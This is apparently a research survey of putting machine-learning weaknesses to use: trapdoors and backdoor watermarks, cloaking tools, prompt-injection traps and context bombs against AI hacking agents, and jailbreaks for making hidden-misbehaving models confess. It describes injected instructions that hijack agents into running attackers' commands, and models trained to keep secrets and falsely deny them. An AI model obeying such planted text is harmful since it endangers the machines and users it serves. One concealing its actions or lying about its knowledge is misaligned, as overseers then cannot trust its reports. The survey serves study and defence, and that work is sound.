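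A general certificate that a language model resists jailbreaks is not yet a well-defined goal, because it would require exact definitions of the permitted inputs and of a harmful answer. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences without such definitions. A proof could cover a narrower claim, such as resistance to any added text of a fixed length, but nobody could prove it by checking every case, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ possible additions of 20 tokens.

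## Can a model's owner put its weaknesses to use?

If only the owner knows a model's weaknesses, she can use them to recognise attackers or to prove that someone has copied the model. Both uses work only as long as nobody else can discover the weaknesses or remove them.

### Trapdoors for attackers

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that defenders leave exposed so that they can spot whoever breaks into it. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, built honeypots into image classifiers. They call the planted weaknesses trapdoors, and the owner sets them up as follows:

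1. For each class she wants to protect, she picks a faint random pattern. On CIFAR-10 it consists of five squares of 3 by 3 pixels, mixed into the image at 10% strength.
2. She adds the pattern to some training images of other classes, relabels them as the protected class, and trains the network on these together with the ordinary images.
3. She runs many images with the pattern through the finished network and averages the internal signals just before the output. This average, $S$, is the trapdoor's signature.
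4. When a new input $x$ arrives and the network assigns it to the protected class, she compares its internal signals $g(x)$ with the signature by computing

$$\cos(g(x), S) = \frac{g(x)\cdot S}{\|g(x)\|\,\|S\|}.$$

The result is 1 if the two lists of signals are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The owner flags any input that scores above a threshold, which she sets according to how many false alarms she will accept.

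An attacker who wants the network to classify a dog as a truck searches for a small change to the image that lowers the loss for "truck". The training has made one such change unusually easy to find, so the search tends to end near the trapdoor, and the altered image produces internal signals similar to the trapdoor's.

With every class protected, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial examples from each of six attacks, including PGD, while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless images. This held on four datasets, including one of faces with 1,283 classes, one per person. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about one percentage point. But a 5% false-alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, the detector catches 94 of them and flags 4,995 harmless inputs, so fewer than one flag in 50 is correct.

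Removing the trapdoors from a copy of the network didn't help the attacker much. The detector missed most adversarial examples prepared on such a copy, but at most 6.7% of them fooled the protected network into giving the attacker's chosen answer. Attacks prepared on the network as it was before the owner added trapdoors worked at most 3% of the time.

Shan and colleagues also prove that an input whose signals closely resemble a trapdoor's will almost certainly fool the network. The defence depends on the converse, that an input which fools the network will have signals that resemble a trapdoor's. They acknowledge that they have not proved this and that their only evidence is the experiments with existing attacks.

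### How an attacker learned the secret

In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) showed that better attacks avoid the trapdoors. He measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random harmless image. Guessing gives 0.5, and the developers had reported at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. An attack that took the detector into account lowered the AUC to 0.46, and an improved version lowered it to 0.02, without exceeding the original limit of 8 levels. With the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless images, the detector caught no attacks. The work took two and a half hours, from first reading the code to the final break.

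These attacks used the signature, which the owner might hope to keep secret, but Carlini found that an attacker with the network's weights can estimate it. The defence relies on ordinary attacks ending near the trapdoor, so the results of those attacks roughly reveal the signature. The more reliably the trapdoor catches ordinary attacks, the better the estimate should be.

Trapdoors therefore fail one of Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a defender's secret, which is that nobody can work it out by using the system. Shan and colleagues had planned for leaks by letting the owner replace the trapdoors, but an attacker who obtains the new weights can estimate the new signature in the same way.

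Shan and colleagues responded with two changes. The detector would compare only a random 5% of the internal signals, which the owner could keep reselecting, and each class would get several trapdoors. On MNIST, random selection reduced the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90% to about 40%. With both changes, an attacker who had to estimate the signature succeeded less than 40% of the time. They call these results preliminary and accept that the attacks break the basic version. Carlini did not test the amended defence.

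*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later attacked a version of the defence on CIFAR-10 in which the signature left out a random sample of signals. The defence's developers confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded their detector, so random selection does not reliably fix the defence.

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) also applies the idea to text. It plants words such as "queen gambit" to catch attackers who search for a phrase that changes the label of any text it is added to. An attacker who runs the same search and studies the results might learn the planted words too.

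### Watermarks made from backdoors

A company that sells a trained model may want to prove later that someone else is using a copy. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, planted a backdoor as a watermark for this purpose. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random label, such as "automobile", and trained the network on them along with its normal data. The owner can then send the 100 images to a suspect model and count how many of the random labels it returns.

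| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Watermark labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmarked | 93.42% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked from the start of training | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmarked | 74.01% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked from the start of training | 73.67% | 100% |

False positives should be extremely rare. If an unrelated ten-class model has an independent one in ten chance of matching each label, the chance that it matches at least 50 of the 100 is about $6 \times 10^{-24}$.

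This calculation holds only if the owner chose the images and labels before she saw the suspect model. Otherwise, anyone could attack a stranger's model to find inputs it misclassifies, then present them as a watermark. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the images and labels in advance, with a reliable date. A commitment is like a sealed envelope in that nobody can read the contents until the owner opens it, and she can't change them once it is sealed.

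Opening the envelope shows the thief the images, and he can then retrain the copy to answer them differently. An owner who expects several disputes can plant several sets of images and reveal one set at a time, or use a cryptographic protocol that proves the match without revealing any images.

The researchers tested whether the mark would survive by retraining marked networks in four ways, with as much data and as many passes through it as the original training. Networks marked from the start still returned roughly the same share of the planted labels as before. Marks added to a finished network were weaker, and on CIFAR-100 one kind of retraining removed most of the mark.

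A thief can also steal a model without copying its weights. In model extraction, he sends ordinary images to the original model and trains a new network on its answers. He has no reason to send the owner's abstract images, so the new network may never learn their labels. A 2019 study by Shafieinejad and colleagues found that the watermark does not survive extraction.

### Fingerprints that copies inherit

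A network trained on another model's answers also learns some of that model's mistakes. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, use these inherited mistakes to identify copies. The owner doesn't have to plant anything. She looks for adversarial examples that fool her model and its copies in the same way but don't fool models that other people trained independently. Each candidate gets a score,

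$$\text{score} = T_{\text{copies}} \times (1 - T_{\text{independent}}),$$

where each $T$ is the share of models of that kind that give the chosen wrong answer. An example that fools 90% of copies and 20% of independent models scores 0.72, while one that fools every model scores 0. To estimate the shares, the owner trains 18 copies and 18 independent models herself, then keeps only examples that score at least 0.95 on them.

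The examples distinguished copies from independent models less reliably when tested on new models. With a pixel budget of 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1), copies gave the expected wrong answer 85% of the time and independent models 42%. With a budget of 0.15, the rates rose to 98% and 75%, because larger changes fool almost any model. Independent models match so often partly because many examples cause confusion between similar classes, such as mistaking a cat for a dog, and other networks make the same mistake.

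The owner therefore needs a threshold. At a budget of 0.025, Lukas and colleagues treat a model as a copy if it gives at least 75% of the expected answers. In a test on ten unseen models, every copy scored higher than every independent model (an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for an earlier fingerprint). This is promising but far from proof that the false-positive rate is negligible. Even if all ten models had been independent and the test had flagged none of them as copies, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

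The fingerprint survived most attempts to remove it. The original model's clean accuracy was 89.30%, and a theft counted as successful only if the thief's model reached at least 85.55%.

| What the thief does | Copy's clean accuracy | Fingerprint survives |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes 80% of the weights | 86.97% | Yes |
| Trains a new network of the same design on the model's answers | 89.22% | Yes |
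| Trains a network of another design (VGG-16) on the answers | 90.91% | Yes |
| Starts from a network trained on other photographs and adapts it with CIFAR-10 images | 89.59% | No |
| Adversarially trains a new network | 89.75% | No |

After adversarial training, the copy gave 15% of the expected answers, well below the 75% threshold, and was slightly more accurate than the original on clean images. A thief who makes the copy robust removes the shared weaknesses that would identify it. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the owner could include adversarially trained copies when searching for fingerprints, but they did not test this.

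These removal tests are from 2018 and 2019, so they are weak evidence of how well watermarks and fingerprints would survive today's methods.

A language model's owner can look for a similar fingerprint in text. *TRAP* (2024) starts with a request for a random number and uses gradients to find extra text that makes the owner's model answer with a particular number, such as 314. Other models should still answer at random, so the owner can test whether a chatbot runs their model by sending it the same prompt and checking for 314.

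If an unrelated model were equally likely to output any of the thousand three-digit strings, it would match by chance once in 1,000 tries. Two separately prepared prompts would both match once in a million. Real models may produce some numbers more often than others, so the owner would have to measure the false-positive rate on other models. Further training might also remove the response, particularly if the developer trains the model to ignore such text.

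### A watermark, a defence or an attack that fools everyone

Adversarial training removed the fingerprint in these experiments, and earlier studies found that hardening can make some backdoors easier to plant. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove that every task learnable with limited computation allows at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack, whatever the network or training method.

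They define all three through games in which Alice sends inputs and Bob has to answer them. Both players have limited computation. Suppose ordinary training produces a model with a 1% error rate.

- Alice has a watermark if she can train an accurate model and write secret test questions that make Bob give himself away. Bob has her model, but he must get more than 2% of the questions wrong and be unable to tell them from ordinary inputs. Someone who trains an independent model with as much computation as Alice must be able to get at most 2% wrong, so that Alice doesn't accuse honest people.
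- Bob has an adversarial defence if he can train an accurate model with a detector that rarely flags ordinary inputs. Whatever Alice sends, the detector must either raise the alarm or leave the model with at most 7% errors.
- Alice has a transferable attack if, without seeing Bob's model, she can write questions that look like ordinary inputs but make him err more than 2% of the time, whatever model he trains within his limit.

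These definitions differ from everyday usage. The defence covers any input, not just slightly altered photographs, but may refuse to answer. The watermark consists of mistakes that a thief can't avoid. The abstract images of Adi and colleagues wouldn't qualify as a watermark, because anyone can see they aren't ordinary photographs.

In the proof, Alice tries to watermark a model and Bob tries to remove the mark. Each has a finite number of possible programs, so by game theory each has a best strategy, which may involve choosing among programs at random. If Bob's best strategy is good enough, he can use it as a defence by running his removal program on every batch of inputs and flagging the batch if the program detects a test or its answers differ too often from the model's. If Alice wins, her questions defeat everyone who tries to remove the mark. They are a watermark if someone who trains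 a model independently can answer them, and a transferable attack if nobody within the limit can.

The theorem does not establish which of the three is possible for photographs or text, and more than one may be. Głuch and colleagues prove that sufficiently simple tasks always allow a defence, even against an attacker with unlimited computation. They also prove that some of these tasks allow a watermark against fast adversaries, so the same task can allow both.

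The theorem's watermark and defence also only have to withstand an opponent with limited computation, less than about $\sqrt{S}/\log S$ if learning the task takes $S$. Ignoring the logarithm and constant factors, if training takes a trillion steps, the opponent gets at most a million. Real thieves and attackers can often use far more. The proof gives no practical way to find the best strategies, and its exact version only guarantees that one of the three exists for some input sizes, not for all large ones.

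Głuch and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a defender who uses the square of the attacker's computation can build a defence if one exists, so failing to build one is evidence of a transferable attack. But a real defender may fail simply because they chose a poor method.

They construct a task with a transferable attack to show that the third possibility exists. The model has to determine which side of a hidden line a point on a circle lies on, and half of the points arrive encrypted. Alice picks points close to the line, where mistakes are most likely, and encrypts them so that Bob can't see that they are unusually hard. Suppose she can find the line to within an error of 1%, and Bob, with more computation, gets his error down to 0.1%. Nearly all his mistakes are close to the line, so he gets about 10% of her encrypted points wrong. The other half of the points she sends are unencrypted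 and ordinary, to match the usual mixture, so his total error is about 5%, above the limit of 2%.

The encryption allows many correct answers to the same input, so the theorem does not cover this example. They also prove that any task with a transferable attack must contain two very different distributions that no efficient program can tell apart. Such pairs are a basic ingredient of cryptography, but it is unknown whether photograph recognition contains one.

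### Undetectable backdoors

Trapdoors failed because ordinary attacks revealed the secret. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem. In the version that works on any classifier, the model checks whether part of each input, such as the last digits of its numbers, is a valid digital signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the key holder wants. Seeing other people's signed inputs doesn't help an attacker sign a new one.

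An owner could use such a backdoor to prove that a model is hers, since nobody else could produce inputs that trigger it. The backdoor can also survive retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives identical answers. The new network's gradient with respect to its weights is zero for any loss function, so a thief who retrains it by gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

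But this watermark would not survive model extraction. The backdoor is hidden from anyone without the key because the marked model gives them the same answers the unmarked model would. A network that a thief trains on those answers therefore has no trace of the mark.

A thief with the weights might also find the part that checks signatures and delete it, because this construction doesn't try to hide it. The version for simple networks stays hidden even when the weights are inspected, but the key holder triggers it by adding the same secret change to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key. An owner who demonstrated her mark to a judge would therefore reveal the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method could have a backdoor that is both hidden from inspection and impossible for observers to reuse.

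A buyer has reason to distrust a secret that nobody can detect, and the same doubt applies to weaknesses that overseers might keep in an AI system. The key that an owner uses to prove ownership also lets her change the model's answer to almost any input. For some simple networks, she can plant such a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers that start the training, so even proof that she used the agreed data and algorithm doesn't rule it out.

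The buyer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. One way is randomised smoothing, which works only if the noise is larger than the secret change. An owner who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses a larger change, and the buyer can't keep adding noise without losing accuracy.

A buyer can also supply the random numbers for training and demand cryptographic proof that the owner followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach also suits only a buyer who knows exactly what procedure to ask for, and many buyers hire an outside firm because they don't.

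## Can people protect themselves through the weaknesses of other people's models?

People who fear someone else's model can often choose the data it receives, though they can't retrain it or plant trapdoors in it. A person can alter her photographs before a face-recognition company collects them, and a business can leave text on its servers for an intruder's AI agent to find. Both methods depend on a weakness that the model's owner would usually like to remove.

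### Cloaked photographs

A face-recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, which are similar for photographs of the same person. To identify a stranger, the system compares a new photograph's features with those of labelled photographs, which some companies collect from the web. In 2020 Shan, Wenger and colleagues, who also designed the trapdoors, released Fawkes, a free program that alters photographs before their owner posts them. For a photograph $x$, it picks a photograph $t$ of someone who looks different and looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

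$$\min_\delta \|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(t)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x+\delta) \le \rho.$$

Here $\Phi$ computes the features, $d$ measures the visible difference between two images, and $\rho$ is the largest difference allowed. People can still recognize the owner in the "cloaked" photograph, but its features resemble someone else's.

The cloak makes the system learn the wrong features for a person's face, so that it later fails to recognize her in photographs she never altered. Suppose the features are a single number, with Alice's real photographs at 0 and Bob's at 3. The cloak moves Alice's posted photographs to 8, and the company stores 8 as her value. An ordinary photograph of her from a street camera still has a value of 0, which is closer to Bob's 3 than to 8, so the system identifies her as Bob. Fawkes's developers reported that it protected people more than 95% of the time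 and defeated the leading commercial services of 2020 in every test.

In the same example, the protection can fail if friends post ordinary photographs of Alice. These move the company's average for her back towards 0, and the system recognises her when over five-eighths of its photographs of her are uncloaked. A system that compares the new photograph with every stored one, instead of with an average, may need only one uncloaked photograph. If the company switches to a new model on which the cloak moves Alice's value only to 1, it can recognise her from the cloaked photographs alone.

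In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) found that newer models defeated earlier cloaks. A company that had collected cloaked photographs could wait for better face recognition. To avoid waiting, it could run the cloaking program on other people's photographs and train its model on the results, which is a form of adversarial training. The researchers argue that this differs from a normal arms race because nobody can update the cloak on a photograph that a company has already copied. If each year brings a 20% chance of a model or tool that defeats a particular cloak, a photograph posted today with that cloak has a 33% chance of still being protected after five years.

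### Tools for artists

Shan and colleagues later adapted the idea for artists. A copyist can train an image generator further on some of an artist's pictures, after which it produces new pictures in her style. Glaze is meant to prevent this. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it works roughly as follows:

1. It compares the artist's style with those of artists whose work is in the public domain, and picks one that is neither too close (weak protection) nor too distant (visible noise).
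2. It creates a version of her picture in that style, with the colours and composition mostly unchanged.
3. It alters the original so that its features move towards those of the restyled version, and stops before the visible difference passes a threshold.

A generator trained on the altered pictures then learns the wrong style. *StyleGuard* (2025) points out that Glaze is hard to compare fairly with tools that limit how much each pixel changes, because Glaze instead limits how different the picture looks overall.

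Nightshade attacks the generator by corrupting the link between words and images (*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, 2026). An artist might publish a picture of a dog that has a cat's features and the caption "dog". A generator trained on enough such pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. Nightshade's developers reported that fewer than 100 such pictures could spoil one prompt in SDXL, a widely used generator. Nightshade is meant to make it costly to train on anyone's work without permission, while Glaze only hides the style of the artist who uses it.

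Glaze and similar tools have done poorly in outside tests. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, showed that ordinary processing, such as enlarging a picture with standard software, badly weakened them. People compared the resulting imitations, and their judgments indicated that copyists could get past every tool in the study. *GuardDoor* (2025) also describes such protections as fragile against added noise and JPEG compression. Glaze's developers had found that it kept some of its effect under compression and moderate resizing. But a copyist can try several methods and keep the best result, so a tool that partly resists one of them gives an artist little security.

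Later work has made removal more reliable. LightShed, a program by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), detects that a picture is protected, learns from public examples what the alterations look like, and removes them. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a student, reports that LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy. This is possible because the alterations follow patterns that recur across pictures. Detection alone need not hurt the artist, since a company that detects Nightshade and leaves the picture out of its training data has done what she wanted. She is harmed when the company cleans the picture and uses it anyway.

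*BridgePure* (2024) trained a removal program on leaked pairs of original and protected pictures. In a test on Glaze 2.1 at a high protection setting, the program used only five or ten pairs of one artist's paintings to remove the protection from a set of 20. By February 2026, a copyist no longer needed a special program. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that general-purpose image models could remove the protection. The paper also stresses that the defender has only one chance to protect an image.

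*GuardDoor* proposes that a model's developer build a backdoor into it. Protected pictures carry the trigger, so an attempt to edit one produces a meaningless image. This protection doesn't depend on an error that the developer wants to correct, but it requires the developer's cooperation and does nothing against someone who uses another model. Without that cooperation, the artists' tools can still spoil the work of a copyist who doesn't clean the pictures, but artists can't rely on them to stop a determined copyist when deciding what to publish.

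### Traps for AI hacking agents

A business under attack from AI agents is better placed than the artist, because it can replace its traps whenever they stop working. A hacking agent is a language model connected to tools that run commands. It reads the output of each command and uses it to plan the next. Much of that output comes from the business's own machines, so the business can write part of the agent's input.

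*Say Shibboleth*, a later paper on identifying such agents, traces the use of prompt injection in traps for them to several groups in late 2024. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, built a system called Mantis:

1. Mantis runs fake services next to the real ones, such as a file server that lets anybody log in or a login page with a well-known flaw.
2. When a visitor exploits one of these flaws, Mantis takes this as a sign of hostile intent and adds an instruction to its reply, in a form that a person at a screen would not see.
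3. The instruction sends the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, or leads it to run a command that gives the defender control of the agent's own machine.

Waiting for the break-in had a second benefit. The agents were easier to redirect once they appeared to be making progress.

The researchers tested three attacking agents on three practice machines, running each combination ten times. Without Mantis, the agents broke into the machine in 134 of 150 runs. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis worked as intended in about 95.4%. Most of its failures occurred when an agent made several clumsy attempts on the fake login page, then moved on to the real service before receiving the instruction.

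All three machines were rated "very easy", but a test on a harder machine can't show whether a defence works if the agent would have failed anyway. On two harder machines, the best agent failed every time even without a defence. A bigger limitation is that the agents used models from 2024 and nobody had adapted them to Mantis. Pasquini and colleagues accept that attackers could filter out known instructions or tell their agents to avoid known decoys. Attackers can also isolate the agent's machine so that the defender gains little by taking it over. Taking over the machine also raises legal and ethical problems, especially because it may belong to an innocent person.

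*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques for defending against language model agents that break into computer systems. Most of them don't use prompt injection. The paper's tool, CHeaT, plants misleading text in places such as logs, file names and unused settings, where it won't disturb normal users. Some of the text makes valuable files look unimportant, some reveals that the intruder is a language model, and some sends it into loops. The techniques exploit these agents' tendency to accept what they read, pick weaknesses that resemble textbook examples, follow one lead until it is exhausted, and lose track of earlier information as their input grows.

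CHeaT protected all 11 practice machines in the evaluation. An important assumption is that no human rescues an agent that gets stuck. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an attacker who has to supervise each agent loses the speed and scale that made agents attractive. This is a reasonable argument for using traps, but traps may only delay an attacker who cares enough about one target to supervise the agent.

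### Context bombs

Mantis tries to give the intruder's agent a new task, whereas Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes a defense that relies on the agent's safety training. A context bomb is a short text on a subject that the model, or the company that runs it, refuses to handle. The defender stores it in a decoy password or key. An agent that reads the decoy stops work, and the defender gets an alert. Tracebit has a commercial interest in the results because it sells such decoys and has added context bombs to its product.

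Its test environment was an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible routes of attack. The agents began with low-level access and instructions to do as much as they could without destroying anything. Five models made 152 scored runs, some in an account with no decoys and others in an otherwise identical account with one context bomb.

| Outcome, average over five models | No decoy | One context bomb |
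|---|---|---|
| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained it and secured a way back in | 36% | 1% |
| Completed at least one route of attack | 91% | 15% |

Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest attacker, went from gaining administrator access 93% of the time to 0%. The subject that worked depended on the model. Dangerous biology worked on the American models, and topics that are politically sensitive in China worked on Chinese models run by Chinese providers. Most text that stopped a model in a short conversation failed in the middle of an attack, when the agent had already read tens of thousands of tokens, so Tracebit discarded most of its candidates.

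The experiment had 152 runs across five models and two conditions, so each model's figure for each condition comes from about 15 runs. A result of zero in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The experiment also didn't include a decoy without the special text, so it can't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy.

Tracebit's October follow-up, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), helps to fill this gap. Its standard environment already contained ordinary decoys, and agents still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. The models and objectives differed from those in July, but this suggests that ordinary decoys do little to stop an attack and that most of the earlier effect came from the text.

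The follow-up extends the name "context bomb" to nine traps that waste an agent's time or misdirect it, including a fake security report that labels the real targets as decoys and encrypted files that take a lot of work to crack. With all nine in place, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs. The fake report alone cut the combined successes of four of the seven models from 39 of 40 runs to 2. Tracebit left out runs that ended in a refusal, so these figures measure deception, not the effect it measured in July.

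The cost per objective rose 23-fold, but the cost of a run rose only 1.6- to 3.9-fold, depending on the model. Most of the rest of the increase comes from agents reaching fewer objectives. The delay may matter more to a defender. After five minutes, agents had reached an objective in 41 of the 71 ordinary runs and in none of the 70 with traps.

OpenAI's Astra was much harder to stop. It still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs with all nine traps in place, although it took an average of 81 minutes instead of 9. Tracebit says more capable models are generally harder to deceive. In July, however, the most capable attackers lost the most, because the trap worked through their safeguards rather than by deceiving them.

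### How long can the traps last?

Schneier (2026) notes in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that context bombs work only on agents with safeguards, and he expects more attackers to use their own computers to run models without safeguards. Tracebit has not tested such models. An attacker might have to accept a less capable model, but that disadvantage shrinks as freely downloadable models improve. Mantis and CHeaT mostly don't rely on refusals, so removing the safeguards wouldn't by itself defeat them.

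Attackers can also filter what their agents read. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) measured the effect of filters on an AI tool for security testing. Web pages with hidden instructions hijacked the unprotected tool in 128 of 140 attempts, in about 20 seconds on average. With filters and other checks switched on, none of 140 attempts worked, and the protections added a delay of about 12 milliseconds. If attackers can filter text this quickly, a trap that uses a published instruction won't work for long. Tracebit publishes its context bombs for anyone to use, so attackers can add them to a blocklist.

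But the researchers tested those checks against the same kinds of attack they had built them to stop. Earlier tests of most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also found attack success rates near zero. A defender who keeps writing new text could therefore probably get past an intruder's filter, just as attackers get past the filters on chatbots. Her one disadvantage is that she can't see the intruder's filter or practise against it, whereas the intruder can buy her product and practise on that.

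Attackers can also make their agents suspicious. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a hacking agent that correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions listed the signs to look for, and 19% when they didn't. Those signs come from known products, so the result is weaker evidence about decoys that a business makes itself. Suspicion can also work against the attacker. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, cites an earlier Tracebit study in which agents warned about possible deception were significantly less likely to do the worst damage. The fake report had a similar effect, since some agents believed it and left real, exploitable targets alone. If attackers train their agents to avoid anything that looks like a decoy, defenders can add the same signs to their real systems.

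The greatest threat to traps that use prompt injection is that developers increasingly train models to ignore instructions in the material they read, because paying customers need this protection. Tracebit expects its own research to end up in training data before long, but argues that it will be hard to train an excellent attacker that never falls for deception, since an attacker must explore unfamiliar systems and follow promising leads. The results for Astra are consistent with this, as the traps usually didn't stop Astra but slowed it ninefold.

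### Repairs, decoys and copies

None of these studies compares traps with fixing the weakness that the intruder would use. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) makes this comparison in a small experiment with a test server that leaked a real key. An agent based on a model with 4 billion parameters stole the protected records in all 20 runs against the unrepaired server. It failed in all 20 runs after the leak was fixed, and in all 20 when a fake key replaced the real one. The fake key prevented no more thefts than fixing the leak did, but in 19 of 20 runs it exposed the intruder and let the server cut off its access.

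In an earlier trial, a somewhat larger model ignored every decoy because the real key was easier to reach. Ghifiardi concludes that a trap has to lie on the intruder's path. The evidence comes from one researcher, one server and two small models, and the agents in the main experiment knew in advance where to look. It also doesn't contradict the Mantis results, because Mantis is for defenders who don't know their weaknesses and so can't repair them.

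*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that relies less on deception. Once a visitor takes the bait, a router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the website. In about half of the runs with this defence, the attacking agent's exploit worked on the copy while the real site remained intact. The agent never compromised the real site in either version of the defence, and in 30 of 120 tasks it reported a planted fake secret as genuine. The isolation still works if the attacker uses a model that has no safeguards or one that ignores injected instructions. The remaining danger comes from requests that reach the real site before the router identifies the attacker.

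### When the defender's own agent reads the text

Mayoral-Vilches's company makes the security tool that hostile pages hijacked so easily, and defenders use it. The attack was essentially Mantis's method with the roles reversed. An agent examined a server, and the server's reply contained instructions that led the agent to give up control of its own machine. Businesses that use agents to test suspicious servers can fall into the same trap they might set for intruders.

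AI Now, a research institute, demonstrated the problem in 2026 with widely used agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the attack, a user asks the agent to check unfamiliar code for security flaws, a task that developers advertise, and instructions hidden in the code make the agent run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. The institute concludes that no change to the model can solve this, because current models can't reliably tell data from instructions. It advises against using agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure.

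One demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed or whether every safeguard outside the model would fail. The filters in the earlier test are some evidence that safeguards can help, at least against familiar text. Still, the general diagnosis has wide support. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never be properly fixed, and that defenders may only be able to make it rarer or less harmful. Businesses that use agents anyway therefore have reason to limit what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text.

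Context bombs have the same double use. Tracebit acknowledges that malware authors used the technique first, putting text in their programs to make AI analysis tools refuse to examine them. A defender's decoys can also catch her own software. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent that had been given the correct key used a fake one it found instead, and the server cut it off. The usual assumption that honest users never touch a decoy is less reliable when some of those users are language models. Tracebit's answer is to choose text that stops other companies' models but not the ones the defender uses, which works only while intruders use different models from hers.

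Better training against prompt injection would protect defenders' agents but weaken the traps they set for attackers' agents. Suppose planted instructions work on 90% of the agents that read them, and a hospital faces 20 AI intruders a year while its own agents read 50 hostile documents. Its traps stop 18 intruders, but outsiders hijack its agents 45 times. If training cuts the rate to 10%, the traps stop only 2 intruders and the hijackings fall to 5. The hospital then has 16 more break-ins and 40 fewer hijackings, so it is better off with the training unless a break-in does at least two and a half times as much harm as a hijacking.

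## Should advanced AI systems be left open to attack by their overseers?

The overseers of an AI system may have a reason to want it to be attackable. A hospital can usually trust its own agents and distrust an intruder's, but a developer may distrust a model that she built herself. If the model has done something harmful and produces a false denial, a successful attack might reveal what happened.

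The idea came up in 2023 in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum. Gleave (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, had argued on behalf of FAR.AI that vulnerable models would defeat many plans for making advanced AI safe. A commenter replied that people could also use the vulnerability against AI systems they can't trust. The commenter's example was a system that has secretly broken into a server, and whose overseers use a jailbreak to make it admit this. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

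1. An AI system may do something harmful and hide it from its overseers.
2. If the system is vulnerable, the overseers can find an input that makes it reveal the secret.
3. They can check what it revealed, for example in the server's logs.
4. Once someone knows how to make models robust, a system that can retrain itself will be able to remove its own vulnerabilities.
5. Solving robustness would therefore take a useful tool away from the overseers.

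The commenter didn't expect this tool to make AI systems very safe, and guessed that the benefits of solving robustness outweigh the loss.

Checking the logs is essential because a jailbroken model may also confess to things it hasn't done. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have broken into a server, and an attack gets a confession from 80% of the guilty models and 5% of the innocent ones. Then 80 guilty and 495 innocent models confess, so about 14% of the confessions are true. False confessions do little harm if the overseers can check them against the logs. But if a model confesses only to bad intentions, the overseers have no record to check.

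### Getting a model to reveal what it knows

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to keep a secret and tested whether attacks could extract it. A second, smaller model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret.

| Secret | Model that keeps it | Auditor | Guesses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold", that the model gives hints about | Gemma 2, 9B parameters | Gemma 3, 4B | 1 |
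| A coded instruction that the model obeys, such as to reply in Polish | Llama 3.3, 70B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 5 |
| Whether the user is male or female | Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 3, 4B | 1 |

The models learned to use their secrets but to deny knowing them when asked. The third model, for example, gave health advice suited to a woman, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The denials were false, since each model used its secret about as well as the original model did when the researchers told it the secret.

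The techniques that worked best in all three settings didn't require access to the model's internal signals. The auditor had the model continue a partly written text instead of answering a question. In some versions, the model wrote the user's side of the conversation. Marks and colleagues, who had earlier trained a model to conceal an objective, suggested that this might work because training may attach the secrecy to the model's role as an assistant, so it may not apply when the model plays the user.

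Other techniques, which read the models' internal signals, helped the auditor consistently, but less than the best attacks did. To test these techniques fairly, Cywiński and colleagues mixed the small sets of training examples about the word and the user's gender with at least ten times as many unrelated conversations, because training without them might have left unnaturally obvious traces inside the models.

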